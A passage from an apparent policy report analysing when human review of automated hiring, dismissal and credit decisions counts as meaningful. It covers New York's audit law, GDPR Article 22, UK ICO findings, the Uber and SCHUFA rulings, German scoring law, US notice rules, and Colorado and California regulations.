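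Some employers avoided automated hiring tools because of the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that people had described giving up AI tools they previously used, and that some clients worried this would narrow their pool of candidates. This is the "give up the tool" response from the cost model. These accounts show that the law changed some behaviour even when the city enforced nothing, but they are too few to show how common this response was.

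Interviews for a companion study give more direct evidence that some employers withheld audits. Several auditors described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These clients had accepted that the law applied, but probably withheld the audits because a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors in the same interviews thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 before the study began. Selective publication would explain all this, but so would better tools among the employers that published, or measurement errors.

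Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see a discrimination case as the bigger risk. The one settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, cost $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine under the city's law. So the advice probably has more to do with the city's record of not collecting fines than with the size of the fines.

Some employers may not have known about the law in 2023, especially small ones, which neither study sampled well. That is a weaker explanation for large companies with legal departments, and the count was still low in late 2024.

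Weak enforcement makes most of these other explanations more likely. An employer that expects no inspection can misjudge the law's scope, hide an audit or never read the law, with little risk of a penalty. Enforcement was weak throughout the period, so there is no stricter period from which to estimate how many more audits a stricter regulator would have produced.

The data therefore show that some employers withheld audits and that some stopped using the tools. They don't distinguish employers that never had a tool from those that had one and put themselves outside the law's scope. They also don't show whether employers in the latter group changed how much weight they gave the tool's output, changed only their paperwork, or had always relied on humans. Vendors' customer lists would help identify which employers had a tool, much as payroll records helped in the French study of firms with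 49 employees. If 150 of the 267 employers had bought scoring software, having no tool could explain at most 117 of the missing audits. Determining whether employers changed their reliance on the tools would require the actual weights they used before and after July 2023, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish.

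## Recruitment and dismissal under the "solely automated" test in Europe and the UK

Europe's equivalent of New York's reliance trigger is in Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Losing a job, or the chance of one, will usually qualify.

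Shoosmiths sets out three situations in which an organisation may still automate such a decision: it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person consents. The conditions are stricter for "special category" data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. The person can then give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", in advance and on request.

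Employers often can't rely on these exceptions when they hire. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found many employers using consent or a contract as their legal basis for handling applicants' data. The ICO's *Key findings* describes both as unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment.

Without a valid exception, the automated rejection is unlawful, so an employer can't accept coverage, as the employer in the cost model could. It can review properly, review nominally or give up the tool. With the model's figures, nominal review is cheapest until the yearly chance of a fine reaches 12.75%. Above that, giving up the tool and screening everyone by hand costs less.

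### Why one human can take a decision outside Article 22

An explanatory recital to the GDPR describes solely automated decisions as those made "without any human intervention". Read literally, this would let an employer avoid the rules on such decisions by having one employee click "reject". European regulators reject that reading in their guidelines, under which token human review does not count.

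That leaves open what an organisation must do to show that its reviewers are more than a token. Shoosmiths lists the factors that counted in a recent Austrian case. The organisation trained its advisers to assess results independently, had them check results routinely and kept records. The advisers also discussed the results with the people concerned, who could ask for an independent review. Most of these factors leave evidence that an outsider could check later.

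The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this standard into UK statute by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B keeps the old restrictions only for decisions based wholly or partly on special category data. For other decisions, an employer can use full automation on any suitable legal basis, as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. Ministers can declare that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

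Coverage is therefore much cheaper in the UK than it was. Shoosmiths expects public bodies to lose their incentive to stay outside the rules, and human review to matter more after a decision than before it. Suppose the change cuts the model employer's cost of coverage from $60,000 to $20,000. Nominal review is then the cheapest choice only while the chance of a fine is below 3.75%, compared with 11.75% before, so the reform gives employers less reason to fake a review. It also gives them less reason to carry out a proper review in advance, which now pays only if it catches errors worth more than $55,000, up from $15,000.

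### What employers told the UK regulator

The ICO published a report on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026, together with draft guidance, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The report draws on more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Almost all of these conversations took place before the new UK rules took effect, when employers had a stronger reason to stay outside Article 22.

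The employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before anyone met the candidates, and for jobs with many applicants or for graduates with short CVs. One company received about 10,000 applications a year for 100 places and gave a personality assessment to everyone who met the basic requirements. Other tools scored CVs and written answers, or analysed the language and tone of candidates' speech in video interviews to predict their personality type.

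Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. They typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually select who would advance, so a human formally made each choice.

The ICO didn't accept this. In the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of its report, it says employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Managers either approved these candidates' rejections without real thought or did nothing.

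One case study involves a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager gave the green candidates a real review, so whether Article 22 applies can differ between candidates in the same process.

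The table shows how the ICO treats the main situations.

| What happened to the candidate | Solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| A recruiter weighed the score, the answers and the CV, then decided | No |
| A manager glanced at a low score and clicked "reject" | Yes |
| Nobody opened the application because the score was low | Yes |
| Staff chose the tool's weights beforehand, then followed its scores | Yes |
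| The candidate answered "no" to a yes/no question about the right to work in the UK | No, because the ICO doesn't count this as a decision |

The last row could create another gap. The ICO reasons that a fixed rule doesn't evaluate anyone, so filtering by such "kill questions" produces an outcome but not a decision. An employer could then replace part of a scoring tool with a few yes/no questions about skills and reject people without any human involvement or safeguards. The ICO's reading is open to dispute. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that a decision can be covered even if nobody was profiled. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) treats simple if-then rules for housing and unemployment benefits as automated decision-making.

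Because the employers believed they were outside the rules, they hadn't put the required safeguards in place. Candidates usually knew that a tool was involved, since they had to use it, but not that it might be making the decision. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, and the ICO considers these a good basis to build on.

The ICO's report summary, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO describes its work as engagement, not an audit or an investigation. It doesn't say how many employers it means by words like "many" and "most", names no company, and didn't study what happened to candidates. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident than average that they comply, so the problem may be worse among other employers. The ICO also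 cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals in which 37% said they fully automated rejections, though that figure comes from a company that sells background checks.

The report is better evidence of employers' intentions than anything from New York. It refers to organisations that "intended to take their processing out of the scope" of the rules, and describes the tension between that aim and the wish to hire quickly. It doesn't distinguish employers who knew their review was superficial from those who misjudged it, and both would have given the ICO the same answer.

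### A thousand applicants, fifty of them reviewed

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter with the competence and authority to overrule the software spends 10 minutes on each of the top 50 and picks 10 to interview. The decisions about those 50 applicants had meaningful human involvement, but nobody reviewed the other 950.

The recruiter's override rate makes her review look more thorough than it was. She turned down 40 of the 50 people the software put forward, a rate of 80%. Across all 1,000 applicants, however, she overrode the software in only 4% of cases, always against the applicant. She overturned none of the 950 rejections because she never saw them.

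Reviewing the top 50 more carefully can't help the applicants outside it. If 60 of the applicants would do the job well and the software puts 35 of them in the top 50, the other 25 have no chance. The recruiter could read a random tenth of the remaining 950 applications, which would take about 16 hours and turn up two or three of the 25 on average. That would be a useful check on the software, but no one would review the other 855.

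The person who chose to stop at 50 knew nothing about the 950 people below the cutoff, which weakens any argument that she decided about them. The ICO rejects the argument that the staff who set the software's weights count as the human involvement, because they did so long before anyone applied and couldn't change the result for a particular person. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores supports the ICO's general approach, since it treats a score as a decision in its own right if others draw strongly on it.

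A harder objection is that recruiters ignored applications long before they had software. A recruiter who reads the first 50 of 1,000 CVs and bins the rest treats those 950 applicants no better than software that wrongly rejects them, and Article 22 doesn't apply to her. The difference is that a tool that misreads an applicant's career history will misread it at every employer that uses it, while someone at the bottom of one recruiter's pile may be near the top of the next.

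The employer would need about 158 more hours of proper review to take all 950 rejections outside the rules. Glancing at each for 10 seconds would take under 3 hours, but the ICO would still regard the rejections as solely automated. The ICO gives employers a choice between meaningful involvement for every candidate and the Article 22C safeguards. The safeguards look far less time-consuming. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for a human to look again, those reviews would take about 8 hours.

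Employers may still prefer to claim that a human decided. Under the safeguards, they would have to tell 950 people that software rejected them, some of whom may complain publicly or suspect discrimination.

### Why Uber's reviewers didn't count

Courts have examined human review more closely in dismissals than in recruitment. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeals in support of members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal. Four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, six sought data from Uber, and three sought data from Ola.

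Uber had notified each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud. They lost a large part of their income, and nobody at Uber had contacted them personally, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber argued that the decisions weren't solely automated. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, but members of a specialist risk team investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

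The appeal court concluded that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

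A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers see the same fraud alert and neither hears from the driver, even though requiring two people to agree sounds like a stronger safeguard than most employers have. Uber couldn't demonstrate what its risk team did, and the court held that against the company, but the ruling doesn't prove that the team did nothing.

The three rulings covered more than dismissal. The court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. According to WageIndicator, the information drivers wanted from Ola included the fraud score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of trips. Many of these decisions are made too often for a person to review each one, so a company can't realistically avoid Article 22 by adding reviewers. It has to rely on one of the exceptions and explain how the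 system works.

The drivers didn't get all the information even after they won. In October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the order.

### Who can find out what the reviewer did

The requirement that review be meaningful prevents nominal review only if someone can get evidence of how the reviewer worked. The person affected will find this difficult, because organisations must explain a system's logic only when the decision is solely automated. An employer that insists a human decided can therefore refuse the information that would help to test that claim. The Uber drivers overcame this obstacle because a court required Uber to support its account with evidence.

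Rejected applicants are less likely to get as far as the drivers did. The drivers knew what they had lost and who had taken it away, and they had an organisation to run the case. An applicant in the bottom 950 may have sent out 40 other applications that month. Even if she obtains her score by requesting her data, it won't show whether a manager opened her file.

The employer's own software could often show, with little extra work, whether a manager considered an application before it was rejected. A recruitment dashboard can log which applications a manager opened, for how long, and whether this was before or after the rejection. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the log would show that the manager opened 50 files and left 950 closed. This would settle the question for the 950, but it would be less conclusive for the 50, because a manager can open a file and still copy the score. Experiments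 on recruiters are better evidence of how often that happens.

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an employer without records can't rely entirely on the regulator's lack of proof. The appeal court's treatment of Uber works in the same direction as the reversed burden of proof in the cost model. But someone has to bring a case or start an investigation first. The ICO relied on employers who agreed to talk, although Technology's Legal Edge reports that it has signalled it may take enforcement action against those who ignore its guidance.

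### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

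The second change could matter more to employers than the first. If it made the contract exception usable in hiring, an employer could automate rejections openly and provide the safeguards, much as in the UK. Fewer employers would then need to pretend that someone reviewed every application, but more applicants would get a human review only if they asked for one.

Member states have resisted part of this. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents their governments, restored the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. The draft would also bar employers from using a proposed exemption from the duty to tell people how their data is used, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

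EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

The package would also change the right of access, which the Uber and Ola drivers used to start their cases. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could try to use that against a driver who wants evidence for a dismissal claim. The Council's May draft would instead require an "abusive intention", but one of its examples of abuse is a request intended to harm a court procedure. The October position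 would still make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Council's press release leaves open how much easier.

*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. If workers find it harder to get their data, fewer will be able to challenge a company's claim that a human reviewed the decision. Nominal review would then be less risky for companies, even if the definition of meaningful involvement stays the same.

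## Credit scores and loan decisions

Usually, a credit agency computes a score that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and a lender uses the score to approve or refuse the loan. The lender usually can't explain the score, and the agency doesn't know how the lender used it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, so the agency can argue that it doesn't make the decision, and the lender can argue that its staff do.

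### How the EU court treated a score as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, holds records on 67.9 million people, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 consumer loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for her.

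She asked SCHUFA to explain. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority accepted this, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the scoring itself came under Article 22.

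The judgment, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases", which was serious enough.

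The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. Even if the bank's refusal came under Article 22, the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain the score. The court saw this as a risk of circumventing Article 22. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused a similar request in 2014, under pre-GDPR law, partly because a person made the final decision. CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) contrasts the two rulings.

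The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, perform or end a contract. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

A loan officer can't make a credit agency's scoring any less automated, so her review matters to the agency only if it makes the bank rely less on the score. The bank pays for her time, but much of the legal benefit goes to the agency.

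### What "strongly" means

The CJEU didn't say how much reliance is enough. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of banks drawing "strongly" on scores. Hoffmann (2023) pointed out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, within two weeks of the ruling, that the ruling left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

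Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to a bank and it refuses 95 of them, which is "almost all cases". If 60 of the 95 also earn too little for the bank to lend to them, the score was decisive for at most 35. The bank's general practice would probably meet the test, even though it would still have refused most of those 95 people if they had perfect scores. A court has to decide whether to apply the test to the general practice or to the individual refusal.

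PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts have disagreed about what is needed to establish that a score determined a lender's decision. The regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome was enough. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive because lenders pay for it and SCHUFA is so central to the credit market. SCHUFA failed to rebut that presumption, and the court awarded the applicant €3,000. A court in Bamberg awarded another applicant €1,000.

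Germany's higher regional courts have mostly required proof that the score influenced the particular refusal. The Nuremberg court ruled in June 2025 that a mere possibility of influence isn't enough (*Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar*, 2025). The Bamberg court went further (*Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts*, 2026). It would allow a claim to stop automated scoring only if the decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening and taking responsibility for it. That is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a bank that made the final decision.

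On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), people can demand details of how their score was calculated if a company's decision on a contract depends decisively on it. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof.

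How much a lender relied on a credit score matters a lot, but the evidence is in the lender's files. An applicant who wants SCHUFA to explain her score may first have to show how a bank used it. According to PayTechLaw, people have so far sued only SCHUFA. A similar dispute reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026). The appellant asked whether a request for an explanation must concern a specific decision, or whether it was enough that the appellant might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The court restated the SCHUFA test, which requires the score to be decisive for a particular further decision.

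### How an agency could know

An agency can send the same score of 90% to three lenders. One refuses everyone below 92%, another gives the score a fifth of the weight in its assessment, and the third looks at it only after checking income. The first lender draws strongly on the score, and the other two may not. The agency did the same work for all three, so whether its scoring was lawful depends on how the lenders used the score.

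Even if lenders reported their decisions, the agency couldn't tell how many low-scoring applicants they would have refused anyway. A lender that uses a formula could find out by rerunning its refusals with a different score, but it has little reason to do so for the agency.

The Wiesbaden case was easier because SCHUFA had built the score specially for TeamBank. A bank that orders its own scorecard presumably means to use it, while an agency supplying a standard score has no such evidence of the lender's intentions. TeamBank's EasyCredit loans attracted riskier borrowers, so the scorecard used the bank's own history of defaults, and TeamBank requested the score for every application. TeamBank argued that the score was only one factor among many. In its final ruling of November 2025, the Wiesbaden court found the bank's reliance sufficient regardless of the other factors, according to PPC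 Land.

### What agencies and lenders did next

Much of the industry's response has been to argue that the ruling is narrow. Bitkom (2026), a German technology trade association, stresses that the ruling concerned only external scoring by credit agencies. On that view, a bank that computes its own scores isn't affected, although its automated refusals could still fall under Article 22.

CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, lists ways for a company to distinguish itself from SCHUFA's customers. The company can give the score only "moderate weight", or have a competent person who can overturn the recommendation. CIPL concedes that nobody has defined "moderate weight". It also says that agencies typically insist in their contracts that lenders shouldn't decide on the score alone. But such a clause is easy for an agency to add, and CIPL itself says it is not uncommon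 for lenders to refuse people at first based solely on a low score, so the contract is poor evidence of what the lender does.

Two of CIPL's other suggestions would change who is responsible without changing how much the lender relies on scores. In one, a lender buys scores from several agencies, which CIPL says greatly reduces the role of any one of them. Suppose a lender averages three agencies' scores and refuses anyone below 90%. An applicant with 88%, 89% and 90% averages 89% and is refused. The scores alone decided the outcome, yet each agency can say that its score counted for only a third. New York's hiring rule has a similar weakness, since an employer may be able to avoid being covered by regrouping its hiring criteria.

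A lender can also adjust the settings of the agency's model to suit the level of risk it will accept. CIPL argues that this makes the lender, not the agency, responsible. But the Wiesbaden judges treated a customised scorecard as a sign of strong reliance, which brought SCHUFA's work within Article 22.

PayTechLaw advises lenders more cautiously, warning that using the score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22. It tells lenders to record how much weight they give the score compared with other factors, and suggests documenting human involvement if they want to show that the score isn't decisive. As in the cost model, such records are worth keeping where a court may presume reliance, as in Bayreuth, but not where the applicant has to prove it, as in Nuremberg.

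SCHUFA made its scores easier to explain. In April 2025 it announced a new score based on 12 criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion is worth a published number of points, so consumers can add up their own scores.

### What the agency has to explain

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

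The agency can't refuse just by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the agency's.

The Wiesbaden court applied this to the 85.96% score. SCHUFA must rank the factors by how much they influenced the result, explain why they predict repayment, and describe how changes in the data would alter the score. It can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The ruling obliges Hesse's regulator to act against SCHUFA, but the court allowed an appeal.

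Even a good explanation of this kind covers only the agency's part. An applicant might learn that a recent credit card lowered her score by four percentage points, but she would need TeamBank to tell her whether it would have lent to her at 89.96%.

### Germany's new scoring law

Under the CJEU's ruling, a member state can still authorise automated decisions by law if the law protects the people affected. Germany already had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was valid, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

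The Bundestag passed a replacement, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, on 17 April 2026, according to Freie Wähler's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text and reasons, and sets 20 November 2026 as the start date. Agencies and lenders that meet the section's conditions can create and use scores for contract decisions without breaching Article 22. They can't use data such as a person's age, sex, name, address, social media activity or bank transactions.

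On request, whoever creates a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential ones, what the score means, and who received it. They must keep this information for a year. As worded, the duty applies to anyone who creates a score for certain purposes, however much a lender relies on it, so an applicant would no longer need evidence from the bank to find out how the agency scored her. An agency might still argue that the section matters only where Article 22 applies, because it is written as an exception to that article.

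The ban on address data replaces a rule that resembled a reliance trigger. Under the old law, an agency could use someone's address as long as the score didn't rest exclusively on it. The committee's report says that the word "exclusively" made it possible to circumvent the old restriction, presumably by adding one other piece of data. Legislators therefore removed the threshold. Bitkom objected that the ban endangers established fraud checks, although the committee says that fraud prevention falls outside the section. The credit agency CRIF argued in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) that parts of an earlier draft broke EU law.

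People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their point of view and have a human decide. The committee's estimate of the cost suggests how thorough it expects this to be:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| People's yearly requests to agencies for their data | 8,000,000 |
| 5% get a result that isn't positive | 400,000 |
| 5% of those contest it | 20,000 |
| Time for each case | 15 minutes |
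| Yearly cost at €34 an hour | €170,000 |

The 15 minutes include collecting the data and writing a reply, which leaves little time to reconsider the case. If agencies and lenders staff the work on that basis, the human decision could easily become a review in name only, done after the actual decision has been made. The committee calls its estimate of the number of challenges very rough, and more challenges would increase the pressure.

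### When American lenders owe a notice

US law relies mainly on requiring companies to give consumers notice and reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a company must notify a consumer if it takes an adverse action based "in whole or in part" on her credit report. That wording sounds far broader than "solely", and having a human review the decision doesn't remove the duty to notify.

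In *Safeco v. Burr*, a 2007 case about car insurance, the Supreme Court narrowed the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirement that companies notify customers of adverse decisions "based on" a credit report. It read "based on" as requiring but-for cause, meaning the company would have acted differently without the report. To test this, the company compares the customer's rate with the rate she would have got with a neutral score, one that treats her credit history as neither good nor bad.

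Suppose an insurer charges $850 with an excellent credit score, $1,000 with a neutral one and $1,200 with a poor one. It must send a notice to a customer who pays $1,200 but not to one who pays $1,000, even though an excellent score would have saved her $150. For this reason, GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, did not owe a customer a notice. The court worried that if everyone who missed the best rate got a notice, people would start to ignore the notices.

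The same test applies to a hypothetical lender that approves anyone who scores at least 60 points. The credit report is worth up to 30 points, and a neutral report is worth 15.

| Applicant refused | Points for income and debts | Points for credit report | Total | Total with a neutral report | FCRA notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 10 | 55 | 60 | Yes |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 50 | 55 | No |
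| Carla | 42 | 16 | 58 | 57 | No |

A perfect report would have got all three applicants approved, but a neutral report would have changed the decision only for Ana, even though Ben's report was just as bad as hers.

This test is close to the counterfactual definition of a decisive output, and a lender with a formula can easily apply it. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the neutral value. If the lender sets that value at 14 instead of 15, Ana's comparison total is 59 and the lender no longer owes her a notice under this test.

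### Reasons for a denial, however the lender reached it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) fills much of that gap. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Ana, Ben and Carla are all entitled to reasons, whether software, a loan officer or both refused them, so a lender can't escape this rule by adding a nominal reviewer.

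Regulation B, which implements the act, also requires lenders to name the underlying reasons for a rejection, such as high card balances or a short credit history. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. This makes the duty harder to satisfy with a form letter, but it doesn't give applicants a right to human review or show that the reasons were good.

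The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders must give accurate, specific reasons for adverse decisions even if they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty doesn't depend on any circular because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Lenders still treat it as current law. In September 2026 the American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, told Colorado's attorney general in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* that the CFPB has confirmed that the duty applies to complex algorithms. The association asked Colorado to adopt the federal standard instead of a stricter one.

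### Does the cut-off decide, or the score?

In the same letter, AFSA argues that high-volume loan decisions often depend on a documented policy rule that the lender applies to everyone, rather than on a model's score. Its examples are rules about serious delinquencies, bankruptcies and minimum credit scores. AFSA wants Colorado to accept such rules as evidence that automated output didn't materially influence the decision.

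The argument works when a lender refuses everyone who went bankrupt in the past two years. A clerk with a checklist would refuse the same people, and no model has to predict anything, so software only makes the rule faster to apply.

A minimum credit score is different, because nobody can apply the rule without the score. If the cut-off is 640, an applicant with a score of 630 is refused. She would have got the loan with a score of 650 or with a cut-off of 620, so the score and the cut-off were both decisive. Showing that the policy mattered therefore doesn't show that the score was irrelevant.

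Humans usually choose a cutoff score, such as 640, with the model's help. If a lender earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,400 on one that isn't, it breaks even when the chance of default is 10%. Its managers can therefore tell staff to refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%, which corresponds to a score below 640 according to the model's predictions. If the lender switches to a model that scores a rejected applicant at 655, she gets the loan under the same policy, because the managers set only the acceptable level of risk and the model estimates hers.

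The managers also set the cut-off before she applied, and the ICO doesn't count setting a hiring tool's weights in advance as human involvement. German lawyers would reach nearly the opposite conclusion to AFSA's, since PayTechLaw's main example of how a lender triggers Article 22 is a knock-out score.

AFSA gives no figures on how many refusals come from each type of rule. If a lender refuses 1,000 people, 300 for bankruptcies or delinquencies and 700 for their scores, AFSA's argument covers only the 300. If the numbers are reversed, the argument is much stronger. Lenders could easily find the split, because their systems typically record which rule an applicant failed.

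AFSA also objects to telling applicants their exact score and the cut-off, saying this would invite gaming and add little to the principal reasons for the refusal. Knowing that card balances were the problem probably does help an applicant more than knowing that she was 10 points short. But a regulator can't tell from the reasons alone whether the lender followed the score mechanically, and it would need to know that to test AFSA's claim. A lender that sends an FCRA notice must already include any agency credit score it used.

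A better argument in the letter is that lenders can test a consistent model for discrimination, while loan officers who use their discretion may treat similar people differently. That could justify lighter duties for well-tested models, but it has no bearing on whether the score determined the outcome.

If regulators accepted a score cut-off as proof of independence, a lender could escape the rules by following the score more strictly. It would only have to write down a cut-off and never depart from it. A lender whose staff weighed each score against other facts might still be covered. AFSA wants those lenders exempt as well. In its July *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), it had complained that Colorado's law could cover a human who uses a FICO score, the most common US credit score, in a lending decision. If regulators accepted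 both arguments, most loan decisions that use a credit score would be exempt.

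## California and Colorado: who must prove that a human decided

After weighing arguments like AFSA's, Colorado's regulators adopted rules in November 2026 that presume an AI score influenced a decision once the employer or lender has looked at it, unless the company proves otherwise. California's regulations don't cover a tool if a person was genuinely involved in the decision, and they contain no such presumption. Both states' rules cover hiring, lending, housing, education and health care, so a national employer will often have to apply both to the same kind of decision.

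### California's three-part test

California treats a tool as ADMT only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, this means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
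- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A senior manager who approves a decision after only glancing at the score fails the second condition. A junior recruiter who reads the whole file but can't reject anyone the software recommends fails the third. The first condition is easier to overlook, because even an experienced manager who reads every CV closely fails it if she doesn't know whether 70 is a good score or what the software measures. California would then treat the tool as having replaced her.

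The test sets no limit on how much weight a manager may give the output. A manager who meets all three conditions and then gives the output 90% of the weight would still seem to count as involved. California's earlier draft, which covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, would probably have applied to her.

An employer has none of the ADMT duties if its reviewers pass the test. Otherwise, it must notify applicants by the time it collects their data, and explain how the tool works and what part any human plays. Applicants can later find out what the output was and how the employer used it. The employer must also let them opt out of the tool or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

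That last duty has an exception for hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess whether people can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. This gives employers a reason to test their software. Testing could help every applicant, while a reviewer helps only those whose files she reads.

California also leaves out many small businesses. Its rules cover a company only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits.

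### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

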